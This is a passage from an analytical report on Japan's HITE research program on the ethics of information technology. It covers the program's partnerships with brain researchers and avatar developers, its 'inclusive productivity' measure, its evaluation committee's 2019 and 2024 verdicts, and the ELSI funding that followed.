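The pandemic delayed the start until December 2020. Over four meetings, the brain researchers explained their experiments, HITE's members explained the history of ELSI, and Shineha led a discussion of the unease between scientists and the public. Both sides then chose to continue. The second phase ran from July 2021 to March 2023, with nine regular meetings and seven study sessions. HITE supplied three teams, one each for ELSI, philosophy and communication. The partners surveyed 2,000 citizens and 108 researchers about brain-AI technology and held two online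 workshops with citizens.

They published the survey results and a joint statement on the ethical problems and the arguments against the technology. A booklet and video showed the researchers' own doubts, in the hope that people would respond more openly than to a display of achievements. An Osaka University center also published five related papers, on subjects such as manipulation and proposed legal rights over one's own brain.

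Ikegaya's team said that talking with humanities scholars had given it a new view of the project, and that it believed the work had gained some public trust. Kokuryo mentions no experiment that the team changed or dropped as a result. The open discussion of objections is evidence against the charge that HITE merely provided ethical cover, but a changed research plan would have been stronger.

### Avatars and "inclusive productivity"

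The other partnership was with Goal 1 of Moonshot, a government research program with targets for 2050. Goal 1 is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time, partly through "cybernetic avatars". These are technologies that extend what a person can do, such as remotely operated robots. The government hoped avatars would make up for Japan's shrinking workforce by raising productivity. The engineers were at least as interested in helping more people, including disabled and older people, take part in society.

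HITE's team, made up of Kokuryo's advisers and other managers, first mapped the problems of an ageing population and wrote scenarios for 2040. It then got stuck until Norihiro Hagita, the director of Goal 1, said he wanted to use the partnership to think about what wealth is. Prompted by this, the team decided to re-examine productivity.

At a seminar in August 2021, the participants identified a conflict. Labor productivity is output divided by the labor used to produce it, so hiring someone who produces less than the average lowers the figure, even if that person wants to work and adds to total output. In November they tried to build well-being into the measure, but could not agree on how to put a number on things like security or contact with others. Visits to three avatar projects followed in late 2022. By the last workshop, in August 2023, HITE had given up on a single measure of money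 and well-being. It proposed to keep the two apart and change only the economic one, dividing national output by the total population instead of by labor input. Kokuryo calls the result "inclusive productivity". It can be split into two parts:

Output per resident = output per worker × share of residents who work

Avatars could raise either part, by helping existing workers produce more or by enabling more people to work. In a hypothetical community of 100 people, 50 workers make 10 units each. Ten more people then start working, perhaps through avatars, and make 4 units each.

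| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100 | 100 |
| Workers | 50 | 60 |
| Total output | 500 | 540 |
| Output per worker | 10 | 9 |
| Output per resident | 5 | 5.4 |

Nobody has become less productive. The average per worker falls only because the newcomers make less than the others. A manager whose target was that average would have a reason to turn them away. Output per resident rises because the newcomers add 40 units to the total, which is divided by the number of residents rather than the number of workers.

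The new measure is essentially output per head, which economists have long used to compare countries. HITE added the argument for using it to judge a technology meant to include more people. The measure still has large gaps. It would rise just as much if the ten newcomers did not want to work, and it ignores unpaid work, so it would not count the loss if some of them had given up caring for relatives. HITE also offered a diagram of how economic and other benefits might be related, but not a way to weigh one against the other.

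This stage of the work took two years, though HITE had expected it to take about one. The final workshop produced some fierce arguments, but Kokuryo thinks the shared formula and diagram helped the three avatar teams talk to each other. He describes the outcome as a first step in Goal 1's communication with the Cabinet Office and the public, and does not report that the government adopted the measure.

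## Did HITE reach its aims, according to its evaluators?

RISTEX's evaluation committee reviewed HITE in 2019 and 2024, but did not say plainly either time whether the program had reached its aims. It praised how Kokuryo's team ran the program. In 2024 it concluded that HITE had produced a prototype of the co-evolution platform, the program's main intended output, but that the goal was too vague for anyone to say whether HITE had met it.

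The committee had eight outside members at each review, and four took part in both. One of the four, Takayuki Hayashi of the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, chaired the second. Each time, the members read Kokuryo's activity report, heard him present it, questioned him and deliberated. HITE's managers then checked the committee's draft for factual errors.

The committee's account of its method mentions no site visits or interviews with grantees or users. It could therefore find gaps in Kokuryo's argument, but was less likely to learn of a failed project or of engineers who had ignored HITE's advice. Timing also limited the second review, because Kokuryo gave his presentation on 18 January 2024, the month when five of the six British-Japanese projects were due to report their results.

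### The 2019 review

In its interim evaluation of March 2019, the committee found HITE timely and, on the whole, well managed. Cooperation between projects stood out among RISTEX programs. The members were especially pleased with the joint work on responsibility, because philosophers, psychologists and lawyers in Japan rarely work together. They had three main criticisms:

- *Najimi* was too abstract. The committee accepted that HITE would define it later, but wanted a concrete explanation by the end and some indicator of whether society accepted a technology.
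- The platform had no clear final form. The members asked at what stage of a technology's development it would operate, who would take part and who would use it after HITE closed. It might be a panel of citizens, they suggested, or a place to find the latest ELSI work on information technology.
- HITE involved too few stakeholders. The committee saw no sign that the managers were pressing projects to work with the people who would use their results. It recommended bringing in companies and nonprofits, and consulting several generations.

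The committee also said that everyone now talked about "co-creation" and "co-evolution", and that RISTEX could add something original only by developing methods to put these ideas into practice.

Kokuryo had objected to the terms of the review before it began. In his interim report of December 2018, he argued that RISTEX's evaluation forms suited programs that start with a known problem and can set a goal at the outset and report their progress toward it. HITE was still working out its problems and even its goals, and information technology was changing so fast that a problem defined at the start might soon be out of date. He compared HITE to agile software development, in which the specification changes during the work, and asked RISTEX to design separate forms for the two kinds of program.

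The committee largely agreed, and said that RISTEX might need new methods for calls and evaluations. Kokuryo's argument is a good reason not to hold HITE to a plan from 2016, but it is a weaker answer to the questions about the platform. Agile developers change their goals, but they also deliver small pieces of work early and test them with users. In 2019, HITE could have named the platform's first users and what they should be able to do with it, then revised both later.

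### *Najimi* as a balance

HITE produced its definition of *najimi* in December 2023, long after its managers had given up the early idea of humans in control. RISTEX has not published what the teams wrote about *najimi* when their projects ended, but Kokuryo reports that about a third of the teams described a shifting balance that the platform would help maintain.

HITE's advisers said much the same at a meeting near the end of the program. One had come to see *najimi* as a rather precarious balance. Another imagined a society that shakes and rattles but keeps moving. The participants gave mRNA vaccines and generative AI as examples of new technologies that people had to learn to live with despite their doubts.

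In his final report, Kokuryo defines *najimi* as a state in which developing technology and improving society naturally go together. Technology may still conflict with the kind of society people want to build, as long as people can resolve such conflicts or at least have the resources to do so.

This definition is more realistic than "humans in control". It also partly answers Arisa Ema's objection that people stop examining a technology once they are used to it, because people have to keep watching a balance that needs upkeep. But the last condition is easy to meet. A country could have plenty of ethicists, meeting places and methods and still leave its worst conflicts unresolved.

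The definition also assumes that people know what kind of society they want, but HITE began because experts disagreed about this. If the managers of a care home want an AI monitoring system and the residents do not, the definition does not help decide whose wishes should count. HITE also did not supply the indicator that the committee had asked for in 2019.

Participants at the same meeting discussed whether *najimi* was close to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems follow human intentions, preferences or ethical principles. Kokuryo regards alignment as a technical problem for designers but sees deep connections between it and *najimi*. He leaves the comparison for later discussion.

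In alignment, as Kokuryo describes it, designers adjust the machine to fit human aims, whereas *najimi* involves co-evolution, so people and institutions change as well. *Najimi* can therefore include changes such as new liability rules, which no designer can build into a machine. But people could also become comfortable with a bad system by expecting less of it, a danger that alignment avoids, at least in principle.

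### HITE as its own platform

According to Kokuryo, the platform was HITE itself. Some projects had hoped to build software for the platform but gave up on deploying it. That left the program's people, events, publications and methods, from which Kokuryo derives six functions that such a platform needs.

| Function | Examples from HITE |
|---|---|
| Anticipating issues and imagining futures | Washida's forecasting method, Osawa's work with science fiction |
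| Creating a common understanding | The three teams' joint work on responsibility |
| Discussing the issues | Retreats, HITE-Media |
| Communicating with the public | The END exhibition, seminars with Academyhills |
| Looking for concrete answers with outside partners | The partnerships with brain researchers and avatar developers |
| Building a network of people | All of these activities, and the work with Britain |

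According to Kokuryo, HITE mainly built these functions in its first half and put them to use in its second. He concludes that the program broadly met its goal.

Kokuryo's list of six functions could help another funder plan a similar program, but it is poor evidence that HITE succeeded. Kokuryo based the functions on what HITE had done, so HITE was bound to have all six. Many other research programs also hold meetings, talk to the public and build networks. The work with outside partners is better evidence, because the brain researchers and avatar developers had their own goals and still gave time and money to it.

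If the program was the platform, the platform would close when the program ended, although JST had said in 2016 that the platform must continue.

Whether HITE met its goal depends partly on which version of the goal one uses. In 2018 Kokuryo wrote that HITE would build a prototype of a platform for continuing work on these issues, and it did. When he restated the goal in 2023, he left out the word "prototype". HITE fell short of that version because it had found no way to keep the platform going.

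### What the projects said in 2023

HITE surveyed its 24 projects in October and November 2023, and 16 replied. Of these, 11 said their research would not have happened without HITE. Eight said HITE had sped up their research, and eight said they would have studied something different in another program. Thirteen said HITE had widened their network of researchers, and 11 said they had met more people outside research.

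The first result is the most impressive, but teams from eight of the 24 projects did not answer. The true share could be from 46 percent (11 of 24), if none of those eight projects owed its existence to HITE, to 79 percent (19 of 24), if all of them did. Teams that had little to do with HITE may have been less likely to answer.

The replies may also overstate HITE's effect. Teams could choose more than one answer, and at least three must have said both that their research would not have existed without HITE and that HITE had sped it up, two answers that are hard to reconcile if taken literally. The teams were also answering their funder, and few researchers would tell a funder that its money made no difference.

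A better test would be to count how many of the 166 unsuccessful project applications led to research anyway. Even that would show only whether HITE caused more research, not whether the research changed any technology or law. The survey is reasonable evidence that HITE brought people together, because researchers know whom they have met. The links between the projects on molecular robots and on responsibility are further evidence of this.

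### The 2024 verdict

The committee published its final evaluation on 15 April 2024, two weeks after HITE closed. It approved of how Kokuryo had sorted projects into five categories and then sought applications for the neglected ones. It said that the way a workshop with British researchers had led to a joint call was ideal, and that no earlier RISTEX program had done anything similar. It also said that the booklets had made a dialogue with society possible, and that the partnerships with JST's technology programs were so useful that other RISTEX programs should learn from them.

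The committee took the partners' requests for help as a sign that HITE had chosen the right problems. This is too generous for the brain researchers' request. RISTEX had no other ELSI program at the time, so the request is stronger evidence that JST needed such work than that HITE was good at it.

The members were now fairly satisfied with *najimi*. They were convinced by how HITE had made the idea concrete, and thought that leaving it open at first might have attracted a wider range of proposals. Some also questioned RISTEX's usual practice of picturing an ideal society and working backward from it, because this does not suit all research.

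The committee was less satisfied with the platform. It wrote that HITE's goal was not specific enough even to discuss whether the platform existed at the end or, if not, why. In its view, the projects had shown that parts of the platform could work, but only as prototypes. HITE had looked at several ways to keep the platform going, but none looked likely to happen. The committee also could not tell from Kokuryo's report how he judged individual projects' results or where he thought the program as a whole had fallen short.

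This last criticism is the most damaging, because HITE could have addressed it no matter how vague its goal was. A program that is searching for problems can still report which of its projects yielded few lessons. Kokuryo lists the projects' contributions to the platform at length, but apart from the abandoned software he says almost nothing about failures.

The 2019 complaint about stakeholders had largely disappeared. The committee praised HITE's efforts to reach people through manga, events and its website, though it still wanted RISTEX to explore more cooperation with companies. But the complaint was about the people who were supposed to use the results, and reaching an exhibition audience does not address it. HITE addressed it better through the two partnerships and the advice that researchers like Inatani gave the government.

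### Generative AI

Generative AI spread only after HITE had chosen its last projects. The committee thought HITE should be proud of having started before the technology arrived. It also said that a society with *najimi* would probably look different after the spread of generative AI. It wished that HITE had reconsidered its vision or that the project teams had said more about the new technology.

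Some of HITE's researchers did respond to generative AI. Hirotaka Osawa, for example, became president of Japan's association of science fiction writers in 2022, and the association issued recommendations on generative AI for users, developers and lawmakers. But the recommendations were not part of HITE, and most of its projects had already ended.

The committee wrote that nobody could have foreseen such rapid growth before 2022. That may be true of the speed, but the technology was already visible. Kokuryo notes that Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT models, early large language models of the kind behind today's chatbots, appeared between 2018 and 2020. One of HITE's two official tasks was to foresee the changes that information technology might bring, so missing the biggest one counts against it, even if most other people missed it too.

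HITE's structure made the mistake hard to correct. Kokuryo had argued that nobody could fix the problems in advance, yet HITE made its last awards less than halfway through its eight years. The committee advised RISTEX to let future programs reorganize their work or run longer when a technology changes. HITE's own two-year extension was for research with Britain that it had already chosen.

### What came after HITE

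Kokuryo considered three ways to sustain the platform. An independent association would need a rich and reliable sponsor, which he thought unrealistic. Universities were opening their own ELSI centers and could take over some of HITE's contacts and know-how. JST and RISTEX would struggle to run a permanent research body, so the most they could realistically do was keep funding programs like HITE.

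He wanted steady funding because Japanese officials in international AI talks change jobs often, so they need researchers who can follow the talks for years, and much of this work is unpaid. The committee supported continued funding. It also wanted RISTEX to maintain the platform itself as a permanent hub and to consider paying for program managers' work.

RISTEX still funds research on ELSI. Its main program is RInCA, which covers new technologies in general and is due to run until fiscal 2028, according to RISTEX's brochure of October 2025. Some of HITE's work has continued there. Inatani leads a study of robots that live with people and form close relationships with them. The participating universities include Cambridge and Cardiff. Another project, which ended in March 2025, developed the system by which molecular robot researchers govern themselves. Hiroshi Nakagawa, who led one of HITE's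 joint projects, is now a RInCA adviser.

A second program, on trust in digital society, began in 2023. It includes a project by Mayu Terada of Hitotsubashi University on the laws and governance needed for trustworthy generative AI. Its other projects cover topics such as fair elections and trust in science.

Neither program shows that RISTEX took the committee's advice, because both began before the 2024 evaluation. The new program that followed the evaluation, which RISTEX launched in April 2025 (JST, 2026), is about care in the broad sense of people looking after each other and their surroundings. The 2025 brochure includes no new program devoted to AI and society, and no permanent version of HITE's platform. RISTEX does run a long-standing study group on genome ethics with JST's genome researchers, which is close to the kind of hub the committee had in mind, but it deals with a different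 technology.

RInCA chose two more projects in 2025, on brain technology and viral infections, but was not open to new proposals the following spring. RISTEX's *社会技術研究開発事業 2026年度（令和8年度）公募要領* (2026), the guidelines for that year's call, covers only the care program and one that develops solutions to social problems under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

The closest thing to a successor on AI is elsewhere in JST. In slides from April 2026, Naomi Yamashita introduces a research area she leads on how people and AI can live and work together. The area, which includes the humanities and social sciences, aims to detect early signs of the social problems AI may cause and to prevent those problems. JST's *科学技術振興機構（ＪＳＴ）の戦略的創造研究推進事業 2026年度研究提案募集に関するお知らせ* (2026) announces joint proposals with France in a related area, which is led by Kiyoshi Izumi and belongs to the CREST scheme for basic research.

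These aims are close to HITE's, but Yamashita's area is mainly meant to create technology, with social questions as part of that work. Kokuryo had welcomed ELSI teams inside technology programs, but he also wanted a separate organization that could support research and practice independently. RISTEX has continued to fund this kind of research but has not created that organization for AI.
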